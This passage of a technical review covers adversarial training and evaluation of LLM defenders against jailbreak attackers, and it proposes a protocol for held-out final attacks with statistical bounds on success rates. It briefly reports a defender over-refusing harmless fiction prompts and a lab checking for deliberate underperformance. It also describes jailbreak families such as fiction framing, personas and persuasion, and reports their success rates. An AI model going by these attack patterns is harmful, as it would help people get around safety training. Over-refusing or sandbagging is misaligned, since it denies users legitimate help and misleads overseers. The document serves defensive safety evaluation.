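A high success rate doesn't guarantee varied attacks either. AdvGRPO's trained attacker presented almost every request as part of a thriller or crime novel. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried two ways to preserve variety. A bonus for less predictable wording made the attacks slightly more varied, but most of the new variety was superficial, and the success rate fell from 83.9% to 73.4%. The other method barely changed variety or success rate.

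They suggest this narrowness may explain the defender's poor results on DAN, where AdvGame's defender, built on the same model, failed on only 10.3% of prompts. They didn't test this explanation by training against more varied attacks.

*Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* measured the narrowing in three runs of a similar loop. Each round had two attacker updates followed by one defender update, so each run ended with a defender update. The main measure of variety was the average difference in meaning between attacks written for the same request, as a share of the untrained attacker's average. After 12 rounds, it was 63%, 61% and 63% for the three attackers. By then, their first-attempt success rates against the original defender had risen from 4% or less to between 58% and 85%.

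The attacks also became longer, which affects the measure. Comparing attacks of similar length raises the three figures to between 68% and 72%. The 95% intervals for the main figures together span 54% to 70%. They are probably too narrow, because late results were examined before the decision to stop training. The experiment also had no run with a frozen defender, so it couldn't show whether defender updates caused the narrowing.

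### Narrowing against a frozen defender

Tava added that comparison in a second study, with one run in each of three conditions. In the co-trained run, the defender received an update after every two attacker updates. The second run kept the defender frozen, and the third kept the defender updates but halved the attacker's learning rate. The ranges for variety are 95% intervals.

| Measure | Co-trained | Frozen defender | Half learning rate |
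|---|---|---|---|
| Variety kept after 12 attacker updates | 89% (79–100%) | 50% (42–58%) | 100% (91–108%) |
| Variety kept after 24 | 55% (49–61%) | 52% (47–58%) | 71% (63–78%) |
| First-attempt success against the original defender after 24 | 96% | 77% | 50% |

By 24 updates, the apparent advantage of training the defender had almost vanished. The attacker facing the frozen defender eventually narrowed just as much, so defender updates can't be necessary for the narrowing. At most, defender updates delay it, by about six attacker updates on Tava's estimate.

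Even the delay is uncertain, because the co-trained and frozen runs' attackers already differed in variety by 16 percentage points by the first defender update, although the runs had identical settings until then. The intervals in the table reflect only variation between harmful requests, not between runs. Still, the frozen run's 50% after 12 updates was well below all four available co-trained runs (70% to 89%).

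The reward is a more likely cause. It depends only on whether an attack succeeds, and in all 72 attacker updates of the first study, the successful attacks were more alike than the full set of attacks. Training on success would therefore push the attacker towards a narrower set with each update, whichever side was updated last. Tava suggests rewarding differences between attacks but hasn't tested this.

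The timing may also help explain an earlier result from Self-RedTeam, where an attacker facing a frozen defender relied on one tactic far more than an attacker in self-play did. A comparison that ends early can measure the attacker facing a frozen defender after its tactics have narrowed, and the self-play attacker before its tactics do. Self-RedTeam's defender also trained differently, so the two results may not conflict.

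### When the defender doesn't learn enough

Tava's defender updates were small, at about 12 optimisation steps each, while the attacker could take up to 128 steps in the same round. In each update in the later rounds, on all of the last 20 pairs of training answers, the co-trained defender favoured the preferred answer over the rejected one more strongly than the original model did. But over the last four attacker updates, new attacks succeeded on 57% to 65% of attempts, about as often as attacks on the frozen defender.

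The attacker didn't need new kinds of attack to achieve this. More than 80% of its late attacks began with the same four words. Attacks that resembled earlier successes were about 13 percentage points more likely to succeed than others, and this advantage didn't shrink measurably after defender updates.

A defender can therefore also fail because it hasn't properly learned to resist the attacks it has already trained on. Neither a fresher attacker nor a more varied one would fix this by itself. This also limits what the frozen run can show, because the attacker might have had to keep varying its attacks if defender updates had blocked the ones it used most. Tava accepts that stronger defender training could change the result. Neither diversity study tested its finished defenders against a fresh attacker, so neither shows how much the narrowing harmed them.

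### Changing the attacks but not the order

Markasserithodi and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that the choice of training attacks matters. They compared two otherwise identical defenders, one trained on prompts from CHASE's own attacker and the other on stored prompts from PAIR. In both cases the defender trained last, on attacks that could no longer adapt.

The researchers then ran five attack methods on each defender. The table gives StrongREJECT scores (lower is safer), averaged over the study's two benchmarks.

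| Attack | Original model | Trained on PAIR prompts | Trained on CHASE prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.51 |
| TAP | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| AutoDAN | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.22 |
| PAP, which uses persuasion | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.27 |
| Translation | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

On the four methods that neither defender had trained on, training on PAIR prompts lowered the average score by 9%, and training on CHASE prompts lowered it by 51%. The order of updates was the same in both cases, and the source of the attacks still made a large difference, at least in this one comparison.

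Freshness may have changed along with the attack distribution, which Markasserithodi and colleagues describe as the only variable. CHASE's prompts had all succeeded against the defender's starting model. The researchers do not say which model the PAIR prompts originally targeted. If it was a different model, the PAIR prompts were less suited to this defender as well as less varied.

The PAIR row is evidence that staleness isn't the whole explanation. Training on stored prompts, which can't adapt, still cut the score under live PAIR by 87% on one benchmark and 72% on the other. A defender can apparently learn to resist an adaptive attack from old examples if they are the right kind.

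### Stored and live PAIR attacks on CHASE

Stored PAIR prompts from JailbreakBench had a 0% success rate against the defender trained on CHASE's own prompts. Against live PAIR, training reduced the harm score by only 20% to 28%. On JailbreakBench requests, the defender refused just 11% of live PAIR attacks, the same share as before training.

These figures measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show how large the gap is between fixed and adaptive attacks. The 0% is a success rate according to JailbreakBench's own judge model. The 20% to 28% is a reduction in the average StrongREJECT score, which also counts how specific and convincing an answer is. A reply that isn't a refusal may still be useless to an attacker. Markasserithodi and colleagues also don't report how often the stored prompts worked on the original model, so the training may have had little to do with the 0%.

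All of these results come from a single cycle, in which the attacker trained once and then the defender did. An appendix adds two more cycles. The average score across the five attack methods fell from 0.479 before training to 0.272 after one cycle, 0.162 after two and 0.115 after three. The reduction under live PAIR reached 65% on one benchmark and 61% on the other. Every cycle ended with a defender update, so the order of updates can't explain the improvement, but the extra cycles added both training and new attacks.

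The second cycle also retrained the attacker against the first defender. Markasserithodi and colleagues do not say which defender they used to measure this attacker, but it was presumably the same one. If so, the retrained attacker avoided a refusal on 62% of requests, compared with 51% for the first attacker against the original model, while the average harm score fell from 0.47 to 0.24. On these figures, the first defender update did not increase refusals against a retrained attacker, but it roughly halved the average harm score. The third defender never faced a retrained attacker.

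CHASE's attacker also came to favour fictional framings, and its first defender came to over-refuse fiction, rejecting 23 of 25 harmless prompts that mentioned dangerous-sounding acts in games or stories. It still failed on 27.8% of a set of handwritten jailbreaks, many of which ask the model to adopt a persona. AdvGRPO's defenders failed on 24.0% to 25.7% of the similar prompts in DAN. The tests and judges differ, so the similar failure rates may be a coincidence. But one loop switches between training the attacker and the defender every ten steps, the other switches after a full round of training, and both left defenders weak against prompts that their attackers apparently seldom wrote.

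### Learning attackers are fresher and often stronger

Many papers compare a defender trained against a learning attacker with one trained against a fixed attacker. An attacker that keeps learning stays more up to date with the defender, but it usually also becomes stronger or more varied, so the comparison usually doesn't isolate the effect of staleness.

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* reports that self-play improved safety by a further 17.33% over training against a static attacker, averaged over 11 benchmarks. Wallace and colleagues also found that self-play made defenders more robust to direct prompt injections in held-out tests. Either result could come from the attackers being adapted to the current defender or from their being better attackers in general. AdvGame's comparison with an unskilled attacker has the same problem,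 and so does population training, which adds new opponents while updating its mixtures.

*MAGIC* attributes the excessive caution of the defender trained against a fixed attacker to the lack of an evolving opponent. But the learning attacker also rewrites harmless requests to look suspicious, so the defender trained against it may have benefited from better harmless examples rather than newer attacks.

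The DACE experiment is still the best evidence that the schedule itself can weaken a defender. The defender trained without a pool of old attacks did worst when the researchers replayed early ones. But that test is the one most likely to favour such a pool, so the result doesn't show that the pool matters more against new attacks.

These experiments give a team more reason to broaden its attacks than to reorder its updates. But the evidence against reordering comes mainly from AdvGRPO, which had a ten-step lag and was tested on fixed benchmarks. The effect of order on robustness to fresh attacks has not been measured in loops with a full round of defender training, where a stale attacker could do the most damage.

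## How to run and report a held-out final attack

A team can measure the gap in its own finished model without knowing how much the order of updates matters in general. To do this, the team needs a held-out final attack, which is a new attack run on the frozen defender and never used to train it.

### The protocol

1. Before training starts, set aside some attack methods, some harmful requests and at least one judge. Keep at least one attacker sealed, meaning that nobody runs it against any earlier version of the defender.
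2. Write down the budgets, the stopping rules and the main measure.
3. When training ends, freeze the weights together with everything that will surround them in use, such as the system prompt, the filters and the sampling settings. Record an identifier for this exact configuration.
4. Run each attacker on a model known to be weak, to check that the attacker works.
5. Adapt several attackers to the frozen system separately. Include a new copy of the loop's own attacker, trained from its original starting point rather than from its last saved state.
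6. Let the attackers practise on one set of harmful requests, then score them on another.
7. Run the last training attacker, unchanged, on the same scoring requests with the same judge and number of attempts. This gives the in-loop score.
8. Publish success rates at several budgets beside the in-loop score.

The team has to freeze the filters too because attackers can adapt to them. *Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation* (2026) compares attacks selected with and without knowledge of the defence. Against a defended Gemma 3, the held-out risk score was 0.87 for the defence-aware attacks and 0.57 for the others. Against Gemma 4, the scores were 0.64 and 0.48. Selecting the attacks with 16 probes instead of 4 changed each of these scores by less than 0.04, so knowing about the defence mattered more than the extra search. On Qwen 3.8, however, every score stayed below 0.05, and the defence-aware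 attacks did better only with 16 probes.

One attacker isn't enough, because if a team's only attack fails, the team can't tell whether another would have worked. For each defence, Nasr and colleagues picked the attack they thought most likely to succeed, which is reasonable when the aim is to break the defence.

Scoring an attack on different requests from those used to select it keeps a lucky attack from looking strong. Suppose an attacker writes 200 candidate prompts that each work on 5% of requests, and tries each one on ten requests. The best candidate will most likely work on three of the ten, an apparent success rate of 30%. On new requests, its success rate will be about 5%.

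Attack budgets need to be set in advance because they can change which attack looks strongest. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) found that changing the number and arrangement of attempts reversed the ranking of two attacks. *Fair ASR* (2026) argues for comparing attacks under the same number of calls to the target, because sharing datasets and judges doesn't equalise the attackers' resources. For human testers, hours of work are a better unit. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes, for certain kinds of request, a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. The institute found vulnerabilities in every system it tested, so a pass or fail result would have hidden that difference.

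### What each kind of holding out tests

| Kept out of training | What a low success rate supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | The defender resists a known method on new topics | Other methods, and prompts adapted to this defender |
| A newly trained copy of a known attacker | The in-loop score wasn't low just because the attacker was stale | Weaknesses that this kind of attacker can't find |
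| An attack method | Protection carries over to an unfamiliar kind of attack | Methods that differ even more from the training attacks |

Google's second attack on Gemini 2.5 belongs in the middle row because it reused known methods but optimised them against the new model. MART's SafeEval belongs in the top row.

An attack held out of training can still be out of date. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), half the prompts in each fixed jailbreak test came from an attacker that OpenAI hadn't used to generate training data. This is a sensible test of generalisation, but the attackers wrote the prompts to beat earlier GPT models, so the test doesn't show what the held-out attacker could do after adapting to Astra.

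The origin of the prompts also affects comparisons between models. OpenAI notes that GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were expected to do worse on these tests because the prompts targeted earlier models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If OpenAI built that set the same way, some of the difference comes from how it chose the prompts.

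Teams should report results for held-out attackers separately from results for attackers the defender trained against. If a defender refuses 99% of prompts from its training attacker and 85% from a held-out one, pooling equal numbers of prompts from each gives a refusal rate of 92%, which is not accurate for either attacker.

A held-out judge tests whether the defender has overfit to its training judge, which the diverging scores for MAGIC and Self-RedTeam suggest can happen. The in-loop score then needs recalculating with the new judge. Otherwise, the gap between the in-loop and held-out scores will mix the effect of changing the judge with the effect of changing the attack.

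### How many attempts are enough

Suppose an attack has the same chance $p$ of success on every attempt, and $n$ independent attempts all fail. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value at which this much bad luck would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

With 300 failures, the bound is about 1% per attempt. At that rate, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

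| Attempts, all failed | 95% upper bound per attempt | Chance of a success in 100 attempts at that bound |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 95% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 26% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 9.5% |
| 6,000 | 0.05% | 4.9% |

To be 95% confident that a real attacker with 100 attempts has at most a 5% chance of succeeding at least once, a team needs about 5,840 test attempts without a success, or about 58 for each attempt the attacker gets. A single success in 300 test attempts raises the 95% upper bound on the success rate per attempt from 1% to about 1.6%.

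These numbers are correct only if every request is equally vulnerable. Suppose instead that each request either always yields a harmful answer or never does. If the team spreads 300 attempts over 30 requests, it has made only 30 independent observations. If no attempt succeeds, up to 9.5% of all such requests could still be vulnerable. New requests are therefore usually more informative than repeated tries at old ones, though the team needs some repeats to measure the effect of persistence.

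Differences between requests also change how the success rate grows. If $p$ varies from request to request, the share of requests that yield a harmful answer within $N$ independent attempts is

$$\text{ASR}(N) = 1 - \mathbb{E}\big[(1-p)^N\big].$$

Sets of requests with the same average success rate per attempt can have very different success rates after many attempts. Suppose the average is 1%. If every request has exactly that rate, 63% of them yield within 100 attempts. If 1% of requests always yield and the rest never do, the figure stays at 1%. A skewed spread between these extremes, the Beta distribution with $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 9.9$, gives 22%. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) reduces the number of attempts needed for testing by fitting a Beta distribution to a few attempts per request, then predicting the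 success rate at much larger budgets. The prediction's accuracy depends on how well the fitted distribution matches the real one, so a team should check it by running some requests to the full budget.

The growth rate can also differ greatly between attacks. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) tested two kinds of attack, with 100 queries each, against Llama-3.1-8B with the SAGE defence. The success rate of a code-based attack rose from 4.7% at one query to 67.0% at 100, while that of an attack based on character changes rose by only 3.0 points. A test with one query per request would have missed most of the code-based attack's strength.

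### Why adaptive attempts aren't independent

An adaptive attacker's chance of success can rise as it learns from earlier replies. Suppose an attacker fails on its first 200 attempts and then succeeds on a fifth of the rest. Three separate runs of 100 attempts each would produce 300 failures, and the formula would give an upper bound of 1%, but a single run of 300 attempts would almost certainly succeed. The attacker that beat Data Sentinel behaved roughly like this.

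For attacks of this kind, the independent unit is a whole run from a fresh start. Three failed runs give an upper bound of 63% on the chance that another run of the same length succeeds. Getting the bound below 10% takes 29 failed runs, and below 5% takes 59. If each run means training a new attacker, few teams will be able to do that many. They can still report how many runs they did and how long each lasted, without applying the formula to the total number of prompts.

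The bound applies only to the one attacker and budget the team tested, no matter how many runs they do. The worst-case score may be higher.

### When the attacker is what failed

A low success rate can mean that the defender is strong or that the attacker stopped attacking. *ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) documents several ways the attacker can fail.

The study used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, fine-tuned on 10,724 examples to write attacks. The Llama model attacked Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 on the same five harmful objectives, with one conversation of up to ten rounds for each target and objective. Four of the 15 conversations ended in a jailbreak, three of them in the first round.

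In earlier trials with 30 rounds, the attacker gradually drifted from its task. After about 15 rounds it began to copy the defender's helpful tone, and by rounds 20 to 30 its messages thanked the defender for its insights. Owiredu-Ashley calls this attacker drift and attributes it to training the attacker on single prompts and then using it in long conversations. Evaluators who log only harmful answers would count those polite rounds as successful defence. The success rate would also level off as the budget grew, and readers could mistake that plateau for the limit of what any attacker can achieve.

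Attackers can also refuse to attack. In preliminary tests, GPT-4 refused about 85% of requests to write attacks. If a team scheduled 300 attempts with such an attacker, only about 45 would reach the defender, and if all 45 failed, the upper bound would be 6.4% rather than 1%. The fine-tuned attacker refused only three times in the main experiment, all against Gemini. Owiredu-Ashley describes this as 3 of Gemini's 10 possible attack turns, but the paper's averages imply 41 rounds across the five Gemini conversations, so the share lost to refusals was closer to 7%. The refusals still made Gemini look slightly safer for a reason unrelated to its defences.

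Three models judged every answer on a five-point scale, and an answer counted as a jailbreak if at least two of them gave it a 4 or 5. The judges disagreed mainly over whether a refusal was hard or soft, which doesn't affect the success rate. They were unanimous on all four jailbreaks, but according to Owiredu-Ashley, a single judge would have reached the wrong verdict in several other rounds. The judges were the three models under attack, so each model also judged its own answers, and the experiment was too small to measure any resulting bias. It was also too small to rank the models. Claude had two jailbreaks in five conversations, which is compatible with a true rate from about 5% to 85%.

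Judge errors matter most when true success is rare. If $s$ is the true success rate, $t$ the share of harmful answers that the judge catches and $f$ the share of harmless answers that it wrongly marks as harmful, then the measured rate is on average

$$ts + f(1-s).$$

With $s = 0.5\%$, $t = 90\%$ and $f = 2\%$, the measured rate is 2.4%, and most of the apparent successes are false positives. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) gives an example in which two systems differ only in how accurately the judge scores them, yet have expected measured rates of 46% and 60%. Using the same judge for both doesn't solve this, because a judge's errors can depend on the model or the attack.

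Several checks can catch these problems.

- Run the attacker on a weak model with the same budget and judge, and say in advance what success rate to expect. Such a test would have exposed the decline of MAGIC's attacker.
- Plant a weakness in a copy of the defender, for example by training the copy to comply with one unusual kind of request, and see whether the attackers find it. This is a harder test than beating a weak model.
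- Count the attempts that reached the defender, not the attempts scheduled. Record refusals, empty prompts and prompts that have drifted off the objective.
- Read every apparent success, as Nasr and colleagues did, and a random sample of the failures. If 300 randomly chosen failures contain no harmful answer, the judge is probably missing at most 1% of them.
- Replay the loop's old attacks on the finished defender. If an old attack beats the new ones, the new attackers haven't found the worst case.

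OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports a useful variant of the weak-model check. OpenAI tested its best automated jailbreak on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks, with the blocking safeguards turned off. The model solved 83.0% of tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it. When the jailbreak later scored 0% against improved safeguards, OpenAI could therefore rule out damage to the model's ability to do the tasks as the explanation.

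### Reporting the result

The table shows what a report might contain, with invented figures for the share of harmful requests that yield a harmful answer.

| Attacker | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | Weak model, 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last training attacker, unchanged (in-loop score) | 0.5% | 2% | 4% | 71% |
| New copy, trained on the finished defender | 2% | 9% | 21% | 88% |
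| Sealed attacker using another method | 1% | 12% | 38% | 93% |

The measurement gap is at least 1.5 points with one attempt, 10 points with ten and 34 points with 100. The retrained copy accounts for 17 of those 34 points, which suggests that about half of the gap at 100 attempts comes from staleness and the rest from the choice of method. Reporting only one figure would hide both this split and the gap's growth with the number of attempts.

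OpenAI reports something similar for Astra's multi-turn jailbreak tests, which use held-out attackers that adjust their strategy during the conversation. It plots the defender's success against the attacker's budget and counts the defender as successful at $n$ attempts only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* also recommends publishing the record of individual attempts, so that readers can recalculate the rate for other budgets. Counts of successful prompts also need careful interpretation. Timm and colleagues point out that successful prompts are separate problems only if they use different techniques, so ten small variations on one technique amount to a single weakness.

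### If the final attack succeeds

In the invented example, the sealed attacker obtained harmful answers to 38% of requests. Retraining on those attacks may well improve the defender, but it turns the test into training data, so the attacker's success rate against the retrained defender is only an in-loop score.

OpenAI's best automated jailbreak for GPT-5.6 initially succeeded on 10.0% of CyberGym tasks, and on none after further safeguards. During the same period, the UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round of testing, often within hours. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block the ones it received, but reports that the institute expects more testing to find similar jailbreaks. The institute's findings are better evidence about what a new attacker could do than the 0% result, which is good evidence that one attack no longer works.

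The team can release the model anyway and publish the 38%. This keeps the test valid and requires no further work. It makes sense if the team set an acceptable limit in advance and the result falls below it, or if the possible harm is mild and the team can repair the hosted system quickly. If one harmful answer could contribute to a disaster, a result of 38% is a reason not to release the model.

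Another option is to retrain and then test with a new sealed attacker. This gives an unbiased result for the new defender, but the team has to prepare several different sealed attackers before training. Information can also leak without anyone copying a prompt. For example, developers who learn that a persuasion attack worked can write persuasion examples themselves. Testers can limit this leak by returning only a score, but that makes the weakness harder to fix.

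Repeated testing also creates a selection problem. Suppose each sealed attacker has a 20% chance of missing a serious weakness, and retraining never fixes it. A team that keeps retraining until a test comes back clean has a 67% chance of a false pass within five rounds. The team should therefore set the maximum number of rounds beforehand and publish every result, including the failures.

The two kinds of test can run side by side. The *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra describes regression tests on jailbreaks from earlier periods and new rounds of attacks with OpenAI's latest internal attackers. A low failure rate on the regression tests shouldn't replace the result of the new rounds.

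A team can also rotate which attack family it leaves out. With three families, it would train one defender on A and B and test it on C, then do the same for the other two combinations. In the earlier example, each left-out family succeeds 45% of the time without carry-over and 25% of the time if half the benefit carries over. The team then trains the final defender, which it will release, on all three families. Against that defender, the success rates are 31.7% without carry-over and 18.3% with half. The rotation results overstate how often the families in the final training run succeed, but they are a reasonable guide to a family nobody has thought of, if it is about as unfamiliar as the ones left out.

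Rotating the held-out attack family keeps the result from depending on one lucky choice. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), which breaks down Franco's results by attack family, shows how much that choice could matter. Persuasion succeeded far less often than TAP against Fable 5, but almost equally often against Fable 5.1. A company that always held out persuasion would have concluded that Fable 5 was very robust, while TAP would have given a less reassuring result. Static templates would have been even less informative, because persuasion and the two adaptive families produced 97% of the confirmed jailbreaks against Fable 5 and 94% of those against Opus 4.8.

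The drawback of rotation is that it needs one more full training run than there are attack families, so ten families need eleven runs. It also evaluates the training method rather than the released model, which still has to be tested against a sealed attacker. Rotation is most useful on smaller models, for choosing a training method before the final run. The families also have to be different from each other. Leaving out TAP while training on PAIR tests little because the two are so similar.

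### Whether the tested version was the released one

A final attack on an earlier version leaves the released model untested. This often happens for a good reason, because outside testers find problems early and developers fix them before launch. The released defender then has one more update than the version the testers attacked, just as in a loop that ends with a defender update.

Public accounts differ in how clearly they identify the tested version. The table includes xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) and OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026).

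| System | Test | Version tested | Account |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent, 2025 | Red-teaming by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Early access, then the released system | OpenAI |
| GPT-5, 2025 | Outside assessments | Early checkpoints | Future of Life Institute |
| Grok 4 Fast, 2025 | All evaluations in the model card | A "near-final release checkpoint" | xAI |
| Grok 4.20, 2026 | Outside red-teaming | An early version of the checkpoint | xAI |
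| GPT-5.5, 2026 | Cyber safeguard tests by the UK AI Security Institute | Not the final configuration | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.5, 2026 | Retest of known severe jailbreaks | Final launch configuration | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6, 2026 | Red-teaming by four private organisations | An endpoint that mirrored the product, with safeguards changing during the tests | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | Fixed and multi-turn jailbreak tests | The model without its production safeguards | OpenAI |

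ChatGPT Agent is the clearest match between the tested and released systems, because the US testers attacked the version people could use. The clearest mismatch is GPT-5.5, for which the UK institute took six hours of expert work to find a jailbreak that succeeded on every malicious cyber query OpenAI supplied. OpenAI then changed the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem in the version it provided prevented the institute from checking whether the final ones worked. OpenAI confirmed that the launch configuration blocked all the verified severe jailbreaks from separate outside campaigns. But those attacks were old, so the public record contains no completed outside test of the final cyber safeguards against new attacks.

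"Near-final" may describe a trivial difference or an important one. Without a value for $K$, we can't use the earlier bound on small updates to tell which. xAI could remove the doubt by stating what changed after the tests.

Anthropic's practice seems to vary with the purpose of the test. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a passage saying that Anthropic checked for deliberate underperformance using transcripts from two partly trained snapshots and the final one. According to an unofficial Chinese copy of the Claude Opus 4.7 system card, which isn't a reliable source for the exact wording, Anthropic ran all evaluations on the final snapshot with safeguards in place unless it stated otherwise. Testing the final snapshot with its safeguards is the right default for a final attack.

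Testing with safeguards removed measures the model on its own. OpenAI explains that the UK institute turned off the classifiers in one set of cyber tests to measure what the model was capable of. Astra's jailbreak tests similarly measure how well the model resists attacks without help. Both results are useful, but neither is an attack success rate for the product, which could do better because of its filters or worse in a setting that the tests left out.

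Even if the tested defender matches the deployed one exactly, the match may not last. OpenAI notes in its system cards that figures for older models can come from later versions than the launch versions, so one model name may refer to several defenders. A published result therefore needs a version identifier and a date, and a change to the weights, system prompt or filters requires at least a smaller repeat of the final attack.
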